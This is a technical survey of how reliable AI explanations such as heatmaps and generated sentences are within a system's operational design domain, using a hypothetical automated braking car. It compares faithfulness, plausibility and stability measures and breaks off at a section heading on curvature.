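# Robustness of AI explanations within an operational design domain

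## Operating domains, explainers and the ways an explanation can fail

The operational design domain (ODD) of an AI system, or "the domain" for short, is the stated set of conditions under which its makers intend it to work. For an automated car, these include road types, weather, light and the state of the sensors, and a regulator's approval covers only those conditions. Many such systems also explain their outputs. An explainer is the procedure that produces the explanation, which may be a heatmap over a camera image, a table of scores or a written sentence. Engineers use explanations to find faults, accident investigators use them to reconstruct what happened, and drivers or pilots use them to judge whether to trust what the system has just done.

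Testing a system's outputs across the domain does not show whether its explanations are reliable there. Rain on a lens, for example, can change the heatmap without changing the decision. An explanation can also look sensible when the system is wrong, and a reader who trusts it then may be worse off than one with no explanation.

In a hypothetical braking system, a camera behind a car's windscreen films the motorway, a neural network finds the vehicle ahead and estimates the gap, and the car brakes when the gap closes too quickly. Each time it brakes, the driver gets an explanation, either a heatmap over the camera image or a sentence such as "Braking because the lorry ahead is slowing". The system is approved for motorways by day and by night, in rain and in light fog.

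### The domain of the system and the domain of its learned part

The car industry uses a definition of operational design domain from the engineering body SAE, which Ryan and McDermid quote in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*. The domain is the set of conditions a driving system is specifically designed for, including limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The standard ISO 34503 sorts such conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026).

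The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a finer distinction for aviation, defining two domains in its concept paper on machine learning. The operational domain covers the operating conditions for the whole AI-based system. The operational design domain, in EASA's narrower sense, covers the conditions for the part that contains the learned model. These definitions come from the paper's second issue (March 2024), and EASA (2026) has since published a proposed third.

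For the braking system, "motorway, night, rain" belongs to the operational domain. The network's input is an array of pixel values, so its own design domain also needs parameters that describe the image. EASA's examples are brightness, contrast and the blur caused by camera vibration. The range of a parameter may be narrower for the network than for the system if the network performs well enough only in part of the system's range. In exceptional cases it may be wider, because some extra variety in the data improves the model. The permitted range of one parameter can also depend on the value of another. EASA's design domain includes the distribution of each parameter, such as how often night occurs, as well as its limits.

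Terms differ between fields, which makes documents harder to compare. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that car engineers use "ODD" for what EASA calls the operational domain. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) instead defines the operational domain as everything that a geographic region and its environment present over a period of time, and the ODD as the subset that the system can handle. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) attributes part of the confusion to the SAE definition, which does not relate the two domains to each other. For most purposes, it is enough to use "ODD" in its everyday sense of the stated conditions for the system. EASA's distinction between the operational domain and the ODD matters for testing an explainer, however,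 because a heatmap responds to droplets, glare and blur, and a test plan that lists only "rain" does not show which of these were tested.

### Noise, in-domain shift and leaving the domain

Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the same lorry at practically the same distance, but their pixels differ because every camera sensor adds noise. Nothing relevant has changed, so the explanation should not change either. EASA defines a model's stability in a similar way, requiring that an input change smaller than some δ alter the output by less than some ε. This requirement covers only the output, so a network can satisfy it even if its heatmaps change considerably between frames. Some explainers also use random sampling and give slightly different explanations for an identical frame. The variation that occurs when nothing relevant has changed is the explainer's noise floor, and a measured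 effect of rain or fog is meaningful only if it exceeds that floor.

An in-domain shift is a change in the mix or appearance of inputs that stays inside the stated domain. In winter, for example, half of the driving may happen on wet roads in the dark, compared with a tenth in the training data. Every frame is still permitted, and there is no "clean" original to compare it with. Suppose, with invented figures, that the heatmaps are faithful in 60% of wet-night frames and 95% of other frames. The overall rate is 91.5% when a tenth of the driving is on wet nights and 77.5% when half is, though neither the network nor the explainer has changed. Engineers therefore divide a domain into slices, such as wet motorway at night, and test each separately.

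EASA's terms distinguish such a winter from driving outside the domain's parameter ranges. Data are "out of distribution" if they come from a different distribution than the training set, while an "outlier" lies outside the range of at least one parameter of the domain. The winter's driving as a whole is out of distribution, though it contains no outliers. An "edge case" is rare on one parameter and a "corner case" is rare on at least two, as light fog at night might be. Both can lie well inside the domain. Since EASA counts the distribution as part of the design domain, a large enough change in the mix of conditions departs from what the applicant declared, even if every value stays in range. Checking the data against an approval that lists only ranges would not reveal this change.

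Dense fog takes the car out of its operational design domain, and the car should detect this and then slow down, hand over control or stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research on monitors that detect an approaching limit and reduce what the vehicle does before its normal performance becomes unsafe. If the car is still driving normally in dense fog, that is a more serious failure than a meaningless heatmap. In light fog, the car is still within its approved domain and the driver has reason to rely on what the system shows, so the same heatmap is a defect.

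### Why a written domain is incomplete

Classifying a scene as inside or outside an operational design domain requires a complete list of the conditions that define the domain, and engineers doubt that anyone can write one. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) give a long list of factors for validating automated vehicles but add that any such list is unlikely to be complete. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also treats listing every driving situation as impossible, and instead calls for test cases that cover the essential ones.

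The description of an operating domain can omit a condition that matters, such as flashing lights. In *PaniCar* (2025), researchers filmed a vehicle with its emergency lights off and then on, and tracked how confident object detectors were that they had found a car. With the lights on, confidence swung widely and at times fell below 0.4, low enough for a system with an ordinary threshold to stop detecting the car. The braking system could face the same problem if it met a police car with flashing lights on a motorway on a dry night, even though motorway, night and dry weather are all on the approved list. EASA calls such data a "novelty" because they lie inside the domain under its existing parameters but would fall outside it if the domain were described correctly, with at least one more parameter.

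*Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) shows how much a list can leave out. Its method pairs words such as "unsecured" or "exploding" with things found on and around roads, such as cargo or manholes, and searches public video for each combination. It has found more than 300 hazardous conditions in over a thousand recordings. Describing them required a far more detailed vocabulary than the existing standards for describing domains contain.

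Even a full list of parameters would not specify how they combine. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes these interconnections as almost impossible to define beforehand where they depend on something like weather, and builds the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition *xᵢ* becomes an anchor with a bell-shaped function αᵢ around it, close to 1 for similar conditions and close to 0 for distant ones. A new condition *x* belongs to the domain to the degree α(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(*x*)), and counts as inside if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. This method captures combinations that no expert wrote down, but it cannot supply a missing parameter. If nobody recorded whether emergency lights were flashing, the method still treats the police car case as similar to ordinary night driving.

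Ryan and McDermid go further and argue that a list of operating conditions in human terms is the wrong kind of list for a neural network. They give the example of a picture of street art on a building, which the object detector YOLO v5 labelled a bus. The conditions a network can handle may differ from those people find easy, and Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that fog or rain will be hard for a network in the same way as for a person. They propose probing the trained model until its actual domain becomes clear, but are unsure how feasible this is. Explainers are an obvious tool for this, but only where they are reliable, and their reliability is least certain in the conditions the list leaves out.

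### Families of explainer

What can go wrong with an explanation depends on how the explainer makes it.

Gradient explainers take in one image, the network with its internal weights, and the output to explain, such as the score *f*(*x*) for "vehicle ahead". For each pixel, they compute the derivative ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. The result is an attribution, a score for each input feature or pixel, which software draws as a heatmap. Computing the derivatives takes only about as much computation as one or two ordinary runs of the network, but they describe only tiny changes. When the score is already near its limit, it flattens out, so the derivatives at a lorry's tail lamps may be near zero even though the network would fail to detect the lorry without them. Variants average the gradients over noisy copies of the image, or add them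 up along a path from a blank image to the real one.

Masking explainers need no access to the network's internals, only the ability to run it on altered copies of an image. They cover one region after another with grey or blur and record how far the score falls: *aᵢ* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with region *i* covered). The result is again an attribution, usually by region rather than by pixel. Some methods cover random combinations of regions and fit a weighted sum to the results, which takes hundreds or thousands of runs. Real motorway scenes don't contain grey squares, so the network's reaction to one may reveal little about how it handles real scenes. One can also keep only the top-scoring features from either kind of attribution and drop the numbers. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls such a selected set a rationale.

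Learned dictionaries work on the network's internal activity instead of the image. A second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, first learns a large set of directions *dⱼ* from the activity that many images cause. Any one activity pattern can then be approximated with a few of these directions: *h* ≈ *b* + Σ *zⱼdⱼ*, with most of the *zⱼ* at zero. For a new frame, the explainer takes the activity *h* and returns a short list of active features with their strengths. People, or another model, name each feature after looking at the images that activate it most, perhaps "tail lamps" or "spray". The name can be wrong, and a dictionary learned mostly from daytime images may have no feature for what happens at night. An active feature may also have had no influence on the braking, and the only way to find out is to switch it off and rerun the rest of the network.

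Written explanations come from a language model and can express things that a heatmap cannot, such as a closing speed or a traffic rule. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single model takes in the camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a driving path or robot action. Alternatively, a separate attribution method can produce scores that a language model then puts into words. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) examines this two-step arrangement in a medical setting. With two steps, the scores may misrepresent the model being explained, and the text may misrepresent the scores.

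### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, and stability is how well it stays the same under changes that should not matter. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two.

A faithful explanation can still be unstable. On a wet night, for example, a network might locate a lorry by a reflection on the road in one frame and by a gleam on the crash barrier in the next, even though the frames differ only in sensor noise. A heatmap that marks the reflection and then the gleam is faithful, but a driver would find it absurd. It is unstable because the basis for the network's decision is unstable. Smoothing the heatmap over time would make it more stable but less faithful.

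An explanation can be plausible without being consistent or correct. Suppose a car brakes because of the shadow of a bridge, and a language model explains the braking three times from the same camera frame. It writes first that the lorry ahead is slowing, then that a car is cutting in, and then that there is debris in the lane. Each explanation would satisfy a driver who was not looking closely, but the three disagree and none mentions the shadow.

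An explainer that marked the same strip of the car's bonnet in every image would be perfectly stable but otherwise worthless. Researchers can check for cases like this by replacing the model's learned weights with random ones and running the explainer again, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts. If the explanation stays the same, it explains nothing about the model.

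Experiments, as well as invented cases, show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined training methods that add a target for the model's explanations, using images in which the researchers had planted a shortcut, a cue that reveals the answer but is not the object to be recognised. More plausible explanations did not imply that the model relied less on the shortcut, and better model behaviour did not imply more plausible explanations. The setting was artificial, but the result is a reason not to approve an explainer just because its heatmaps highlight vehicles. The temptation to trust a plausible explanation is even greater with text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output.

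Faithfulness is also the hardest of these properties to measure, since nobody can directly observe what determined an output. Researchers use substitute tests, which mostly involve changing the input and measuring the effect on the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows that different tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition with two conditions. "Agreement" requires the scores to predict, within a set tolerance, the effect of intervening on the input. "Validity" requires the interventions to be of a kind that the model met in training. The definition was proposed for language models, but it also applies to image models. For example, if a heatmap implies that covering the tail lamps would lower the vehicle score by 0.3, one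 can test this by covering them, but the result counts only if the network was trained on images with parts covered in that way. A claim that an explainer is "90% faithful" therefore needs to include the name of the test.

### When the system is wrong

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, whether or not that decision was good. The braking system therefore has four possible cases, because a good or bad decision can come with either a faithful or an unfaithful explanation.

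| | Explanation faithful | Explanation unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| System right | The car brakes for a slowing lorry. The heatmap marks the lorry's rear, and the detection depends on it. | The car brakes for a slowing lorry. The heatmap marks the lorry's rear, but the detection depends on the shadow beneath it. |
| System wrong | The car brakes for the shadow of a bridge. The heatmap marks the shadow. | The car brakes for the shadow of a bridge. The sentence reads "the lorry ahead is slowing", while the lorry keeps its speed. |

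In the upper right-hand cell, the harm comes later, when engineers who believe that the network relies on the lorry's rear expect it to work equally well at night, when there is no shadow. The lower right-hand cell is the typical joint failure, in which the system is wrong and its explanation is misleading.

Separate averages for the system and the explainer do not show how often both fail on the same case. Suppose that in 10,000 frames the system is wrong in 100 and the explanation is unfaithful in 500. If the two faults were independent, about five frames would have both. But spray on the lens can disrupt both the network and the explainer, so an explainer that is faithful in 95% of frames could still be unfaithful in all 100 where the system is wrong.

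Safety engineers might reasonably ask that an explanation not fail where the system fails. When the system makes a wrong decision, the explanation would have to both stay faithful to that decision and let a reader see that the decision is wrong.

A faithful explanation may give no sign of an error. For example, the network may detect a lorry correctly but misjudge its distance, so that the car brakes too late. The heatmap correctly shows that the estimate came from the lorry's rear, but it would look the same if the estimate were right. An explanation can also reveal an error even if it is unfaithful. The sentence "the road ahead is clear" alerts the driver when a lorry fills the windscreen, whether or not it reflects why the car failed to brake. If the network misses a vehicle altogether, there may be no explanation at all, because the braking system shows one only when it brakes.

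The demands also call for different evidence. Engineers can test for faithfulness by changing the input, and *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* cites an argument by Jacovi and Goldberg that faithfulness, unlike plausibility, can be assessed without human judgement. Testing whether an explanation exposes errors requires people, a set of decisions known to be right or wrong, and a count of how often the explanation helped people tell which was which. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test that comes close, which checks whether readers can predict a model's behaviour from its explanations. But a reader could correctly predict that the car will brake for dark patches on the road without knowing whether the patch ahead is a shadow or a tyre. To know that, the reader needs a view of the road that does not come through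 the same camera, which the driver has but a remote operator watching the fogged image does not.

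## How to measure whether an explanation is stable

A stability test takes one input, alters it in a way that should not matter, runs the explainer again and compares the two explanations. The test's designer must decide which altered inputs count as neighbours, how to measure the distance between two explanations, and whether to report the largest distance, the average, or the share of distances above some limit. Because of these choices, an explainer can do well on one published measure and badly on another.

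### Ratios and largest changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz ratio. It divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, at the worst point nearby:

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, for all x′ within a distance r of x.

E(x) is the list of attribution scores for the input x, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. The measure covers only nearby inputs because nobody expects unrelated images to share an explanation. For most explainers, the search cannot use calculus to find the worst neighbour, so it tries neighbours one at a time and uses each result to choose the next. The ratio has no natural pass mark. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare it between explainers and treat what counts as reasonable as dependent on the application.

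Suppose a network's score for "vehicle ahead" is f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), where the inputs are the signals from a lorry's left and right tail lamps. At (1.00, 0.99) the left lamp sets the score and the gradient is (1, 0), while at (0.99, 1.00) the right lamp sets it and the gradient is (0, 1). The score is 1.00 at both points. The input has moved by about 0.014 and the gradient by about 1.41, so the ratio of gradient change to input change is 100. A step from (1.00, 0.99) to just past the tie at (0.995, 0.995) is half as long and gives a ratio of almost 200. The ratio grows without limit as the starting point gets closer to the tie.

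Gradients in real networks jump in the same way wherever a unit switches on or off. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that the Lipschitz ratio can then be infinite, and propose maximum sensitivity, which leaves out the division:

S(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖, for all x′ within a distance r of x.

This measure stays finite as long as the attribution scores do. For the tail lamps at (1.00, 0.99), it is 1.41 if r is greater than 0.0071, the distance to the tie, and zero if r is smaller. The result therefore depends heavily on r, and it doesn't show how close the jump is. For the braking camera, r should at least cover the sensor's noise. Both measures also depend on the scale of the attributions, so an explainer whose scores are ten times as large will look ten times as unstable unless the tester rescales them.

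### Comparing rankings

A driver looking at a heatmap notices the brightest regions but never sees the underlying numbers, so rank measures come closer to what the driver perceives. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two explanations have in common. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients compare the full orderings and range from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. In the tail-lamp example, the overlap for k = 1 is zero and Spearman's coefficient is −1.

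Rankings avoid the problem of scale but discard the size of the scores. A change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) reverses the order although the scores barely differ, while a change from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.51, 0.49) leaves the order intact although the second feature now matters almost as much as the first. Most pixels in a real heatmap score close to zero and their order is largely noise, yet Spearman's coefficient counts them like any others. Top-k overlap can fall sharply when a heatmap shifts sideways by one pixel, a change no driver would notice. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier warning that rank measures can penalise changes unfairly and so make an explainer look less robust than it is.

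In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) measure the stability of an explanation for tabular data by averaging the Spearman coefficients between it and the explanations of neighbouring data points. A category such as road type usually enters a network as several yes-or-no columns, nearly all of them zero. To handle near-zero feature scores, they combine these columns into one feature before ranking.

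Vascotto and colleagues also choose neighbours in a way that suits an operating domain. The simple method adds random noise to the numbers and switches categories at random, which can produce combinations that never occur, such as snowfall at 30 °C. Their alternative moves each data point part of the way towards a typical example from a nearby group in the real data. Both methods discard any neighbour that changes the model's prediction. The researchers then compare each new case with similar cases they have already scored. If the new case has a high score but the similar cases have low ones, they label it uncertain instead of stable.

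### Average drift and the Explanation Reliability Index

The measures above mostly deal with small changes to one input. In service, other things change too: engineers retrain the network, the seasons turn, and one frame follows another. In February 2026, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise*, introduced the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), which applies one formula to all of these. The drift Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after many small, harmless changes. The index is 1/(1 + Δ), so no drift gives 1, a drift of 1 gives 0.5, and a drift of 9 gives 0.1. It has five versions:

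- The noise version adds small random disturbances to the input.
- The redundancy version makes one feature an ever closer copy of another, as when a table holds the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. It then checks whether merging the two changes the explanation.
- The model-update version compares explanations of the same input from successive training checkpoints, or from networks trained with different random seeds.
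- The distribution-shift version compares the average explanation over one set of inputs with the average over another.
- The time version compares explanations at neighbouring time steps.

The clearest benchmark results are for integrated gradients, the gradient variant that follows a path from a blank image. On a network that classifies small photographs from CIFAR-10, it scored 0.9921 for noise, 0.8117 for redundancy and 0.9868 for model updates. Despite these high scores, the heatmaps mostly traced edges, and removing the top-ranked pixels did not steadily lower the network's confidence. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that the explainer was reliable by their definition but did not necessarily highlight meaningful features.

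The same explainer's model-update score varied widely on other data, at about 0.93 for forecasts of Norwegian electricity demand, 0.68 for brain recordings and 0.32 for recognising people's activities from motion sensors. These figures need caution because the paper's main table labels them as drift, for which higher is worse, while its appendix describes them as reliability, for which higher is better. One entry in the table is −0.2885, which is impossible for a distance. The appendix also describes the score as a cosine similarity, which can be negative, and this may explain the confusion. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking explainers. It also lists zero drift everywhere for MCIR, a method developed by the same authors, but that result holds by construction.

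Because the index is calculated from drift, it depends on the scale of the attributions. The tail-lamp flip has a drift of 1.41 and so an index of 0.41, but if all the attributions were a hundred times smaller, the index would be 0.99. Sengupta and colleagues tried three distance measures and found that the ranking of the explainers hardly changed (rank correlation of at least 0.92). An index of 0.95 still means little without the distance measure, the scaling and the explainer's noise floor for comparison.

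The distribution-shift version is the weakest of the five, although it sounds the most relevant to an operating domain. It compares average explanations, so it can miss changes in individual ones. Suppose half of a car's daytime frames have the attribution (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), and that after dark every scene gets the opposite attribution. Every explanation has changed, but the average is still (0.5, 0.5) and the index is a perfect 1. Conversely, more night driving in winter moves the average explanation even if nothing changes within any slice. The paper's experiments compute only the other four versions.

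### Searching for the worst case and counting rare ones

Random sampling can greatly underestimate maximum sensitivity, as Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *SAFARI*, although Yeh and colleagues saw being able to estimate it this way as its main attraction. *SAFARI* instead searches for the worst case with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 slightly altered copies of an image and favours those whose explanation has changed most while the classification has stayed the same. It then swaps pixels between pairs of copies, alters a few more at random, and repeats the cycle 500 times. The algorithm needs only the inputs and outputs of the network and explainer, so it works on masking explainers as well as gradient ones.

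With half a million trials each, the genetic algorithm found a maximum sensitivity of 328 on CIFAR-10, and random sampling found 39. On photographs of faces, they found 192 and 11 respectively. A maximum found by random sampling is therefore a lower bound and may be far below the true maximum. The genetic algorithm may also miss the true maximum.

Huang and colleagues also estimate how rare misinterpretations are. They count an explanation as inconsistent if its correlation with the original falls below 0.4 while the classification stays the same. Ordinary sampling could need millions of trials to find one such case, so they use subset simulation, a technique from structural engineering. The method first sets a mild limit that about a tenth of the samples exceed. It then generates new samples from those, all beyond the first limit, and sets a stricter limit that a tenth of the new samples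 exceed. The event's probability is the product of these fractions, so five steps of a tenth each give a probability of one in 100,000.

For one set of handwritten digits, the misinterpretation probability was about five in a million. Subset simulation estimated it with 15,000 samples, while ordinary sampling would have needed 11 million for the same precision.

### Worst case, average or probability

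Invented figures for three explainers show how much depends on the choice of summary.

| How the explanation changes | Largest change | Average change | Share of changes above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1.0 in one case in a hundred, otherwise not at all | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| By 0.01 in every case | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0% |
| By 1.0 in one case in a million, otherwise not at all | 1.0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |

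An explainer that sometimes fails badly can have the same average score as one whose explanations always shift slightly, and the ERI gives both 0.99. The worst-case score does not show whether drivers would meet the failure every day or almost never.

*SAFARI* gives a real example of the second problem. The researchers retrained a digit classifier on deliberately disturbed images. In the worst case, the correlation between explanations rose only from 0.06 to 0.21, still below the minimum acceptable value of 0.4. But the typical probability of a misinterpretation fell from about 2% to less than one in a trillion.

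The probability measure suits the domain best if engineers know how often each condition occurs, because they can weight it by those frequencies. Let *wₛ* be the share of driving in slice *s*, and *pₛ* the probability that a harmless change in that slice produces a substantially different explanation. The rate for the whole domain is Σ *wₛpₛ*, and if the mix of driving changes, engineers only need to update the weights. Testers still need to report each *pₛ* as well as the total.

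In *SAFARI*, Huang and colleagues draw altered images uniformly from a small region around each original, so "one in a trillion" is a probability under random pixel changes, not under the conditions a camera encounters on the road. Their formula allows any distribution of changes, however, so a tester could substitute recorded sensor noise or droplets on a lens.

Worst-case measures are the right choice when nobody knows how often different inputs occur, or when someone might deliberately alter the input, for example by putting a sticker on a vehicle. Averages take little computation and are good enough for comparing two versions of the same explainer, provided that another check would catch large, rare changes.

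### Separating the explainer from the model

Critics object that these scores measure the model's own sensitivity. If the evidence a network uses changes between frames, a faithful explanation changes too and gets a worse stability score. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection themselves.

Mathematical analysis partly supports this. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) analyses SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME, which fits a simple linear model to such copies. For both, the Lipschitz ratio is at most the network's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the amount of noise in the copies. With the explainer's settings fixed, a steeper network therefore has a weaker guarantee. This is consistent with *SAFARI*, where the gain in stability came from retraining the digit classifier itself.

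The tail lamp example shows, however, that stability depends on the explainer as well as the model. The model itself is stable, because its output, max(x₁, x₂), never changes by more than the input does. A masking explainer, which sets one lamp at a time to zero, gives an attribution of (0.01, 0) at (1.00, 0.99), because without the left lamp the score falls only to 0.99. At (0.99, 1.00) it gives (0, 0.01). The attribution moves by 0.014, exactly as far as the input, so the ratio is 1, compared with 100 for the gradient. But the ranking still reverses, so a rank measure would give both explainers the worst possible score.

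Kiourti and colleagues tried to separate the two influences with output similarity-based robustness, a measure they published in December 2025. They argue that two images that look alike to a person may differ to the network. In one of their tests, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the classification of about half the copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it for 85%. Their measure therefore counts an altered image as a neighbour only if it is close to the original and the network's raw score for the predicted class differs by no more than a set amount δ. The result is the average distance between the original's explanation and those of its neighbours. To produce the neighbours, they train a small image generator for each original, which takes between 46 seconds and three minutes.

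They tested the new measure on pairs of networks, one well trained and one badly trained, for digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and chest X-rays. On CIFAR-10, the two networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last among the explainers for the good network and fourth for the bad one. The new measure ranked the explainers in the same order for both networks on all three kinds of image.

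This evidence is useful, but it does not settle the objection. A consistent order could have other causes. For example, the measure uses plain distance, so an explainer that produces larger numbers might score as less robust on every network. The experiments also used a large δ, so in practice the neighbours had to share little more than their predicted class. Furthermore, a network can give two inputs the same output for different reasons. The two tail-lamp inputs have exactly the same output and count as neighbours under this definition, yet the gradient flips between them.

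Engineers choosing between explainers for a fixed network want to separate the explainer's faults from the network's. But knowing which is at fault doesn't help a driver whose heatmap jumps from frame to frame, so an approval test should score the network and explainer together.

### Constant explanations and changes that ought to happen

A constant explainer, such as the one that always marks the same strip of bonnet, has a Lipschitz ratio of 0, a maximum sensitivity of 0, a top-k overlap of 100% and an ERI of 1. These scores stay the same if similarity is measured by output, because the distance between identical explanations is zero whichever neighbours are chosen. For this reason, Yeh and colleagues describe the explanation that scores best on their own sensitivity measure as vacuous.

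Sengupta and colleagues scored several explainers for stability over time, then tested how well a simple model could predict using only the features each explainer ranked highest. The constant explainer scored 1.0000 for stability, but its features explained none of the variation in the data. Gradient times input, a common explainer that multiplies each gradient by the value of its feature, scored only 0.2052, but its features explained 87% of the variation. In another of their tests, integrated gradients combined high stability with the most useful features. The stability score alone therefore does not show whether an explainer's features are useful.

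An explanation should change when the basis of the output changes. If a car cuts in ahead of the lorry and the braking system reacts to it, the heatmap should move to the car at once, even though this lowers the heatmap's stability over time. The explanation should also change if the output stays the same but is now based on different evidence, or if the network uses different cues after retraining.

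Some tests penalise an explanation for failing to change. *SAFARI*'s second category of misinterpretation covers cases where a small alteration makes the network misclassify an image but the explanation stays nearly the same (a correlation above 0.6). An explainer that always produces the same heatmap fails in every such case. Yeh and colleagues ran the random-weights check on an image classifier, randomising only its final layer. For five explainers, the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after was between 0.10 and 0.18, so the heatmaps had changed almost completely, as they should. When the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, as many heatmap displays do, the correlation rose to about 0.6 for four of the five, so a display of that kind can look much the same whether or not the network works.

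## Gradient-based explanations and small changes to the input

Gradient explainers were the first to be deliberately attacked, and the attacks showed that a network's output can stay the same while its gradient changes completely. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM all use derivatives of the network's score, but small changes to the input disrupt each one differently.

### Plain gradients

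For a plain gradient, the explainer starts from one output number *f*(*x*), usually the raw score of the predicted class, and works backwards through the layers with the chain rule to get each pixel's derivative,

*aᵢ* = ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes these values as the first-order Taylor coefficients of *f*, which means that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + Σ *aᵢδᵢ* for a small enough change *δ*. How small depends on the network. Many image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive signal unchanged and otherwise output zero. A network with one layer of them computes

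*f*(*x*) = Σ *vⱼ* max(0, *wⱼ*·*x* + *cⱼ*),

and its gradient is the sum of *vⱼwⱼ* over the units that are on. As long as the same units stay on, the score is exactly linear and the gradient is constant. When unit *j* switches, its signal is passing through zero, so the score does not jump. The gradient, however, gains or loses all of *vⱼwⱼ* at once, as it did for the two tail lamps. A deep network has a great many such units, and sensor noise can switch some of them between one frame and the next.

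The choice of score can also make explanations unstable. If noise changes the predicted class, the explainer differentiates a different class's score. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) excludes this case by comparing only neighbouring images with the same prediction. The display can add instability too. Where the score is nearly flat, all its derivatives are close to zero, but most software stretches each heatmap to full brightness, so tiny differences between the derivatives can produce a vivid pattern.

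### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients start from a baseline image *b*, often plain black, and fade it into the real image in equal steps. The explainer computes the gradient at each step, averages the results, and multiplies each pixel's average by the amount the pixel has changed:

*aᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*)) d*t*.

The scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*) because, by the chain rule, their sum is the total change in *f* along the path. With a black baseline and a single step, the method reduces to gradient times input.

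Averaging gradients helps when the score has fine ripples. Suppose that *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ + 0.01 sin(100*x*₂). At *x*₂ = 0 the gradient is (1, 1), and at *x*₂ = 0.0314 it is (1, −1), although the score is almost the same. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give (*x*₁, 0.01 sin(100*x*₂)), so the second input's attribution is at most 0.01 in size. On 100 handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues found that integrated gradients were more stable than gradient times input, in the worst case and under random changes. They attribute this to the baseline, which helps the method avoid abrupt jumps in the gradient.

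Averaging does not help when the whole path lies on one side of a switch. For the tail lamps, the path from black to (1.00, 0.99) stays on the left lamp's side, so integrated gradients give (1.00, 0). For (0.99, 1.00), they give (0, 1.00). The fixed sum does not prevent this because it limits only the total, not how the explainer divides it among the pixels.

The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel always scores zero, because *xᵢ* − *bᵢ* is zero. A dark lorry at night could therefore get almost no attribution even if the network depends on its outline. A change in camera exposure also alters every pixel's score, because it changes *xᵢ* − *bᵢ*.

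### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) takes derivatives with respect to the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids *Aᵏ*, often of only 7 × 7 cells, and each grid responds to a different learned pattern. The explainer averages the derivatives over the *Z* cells of each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and removes negative values:

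*uₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*f*/∂*Aᵏᵢⱼ*, and heatmap = max(0, Σ *uₖAᵏ*).

Finally, it enlarges the result to the size of the image. In a 224 × 224 image, each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the heatmap cannot change sharply from one pixel to the next.

The weights can still jump if there are ReLUs above the last convolutional layer, as in the older image network VGG16. In ResNet50, only an average and a weighted sum lie between that layer and the class score, so the weights are the same for every image of a class. Any instability in ResNet50 comes from the grids or from the cut at zero, which can make a faint region appear in one frame and vanish in the next.

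This smoothness makes the explanations less faithful to the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that methods such as Grad-CAM in effect explain a smoother substitute for the network, and they call the resulting distortion the "explanation gap".

### The curvature argument

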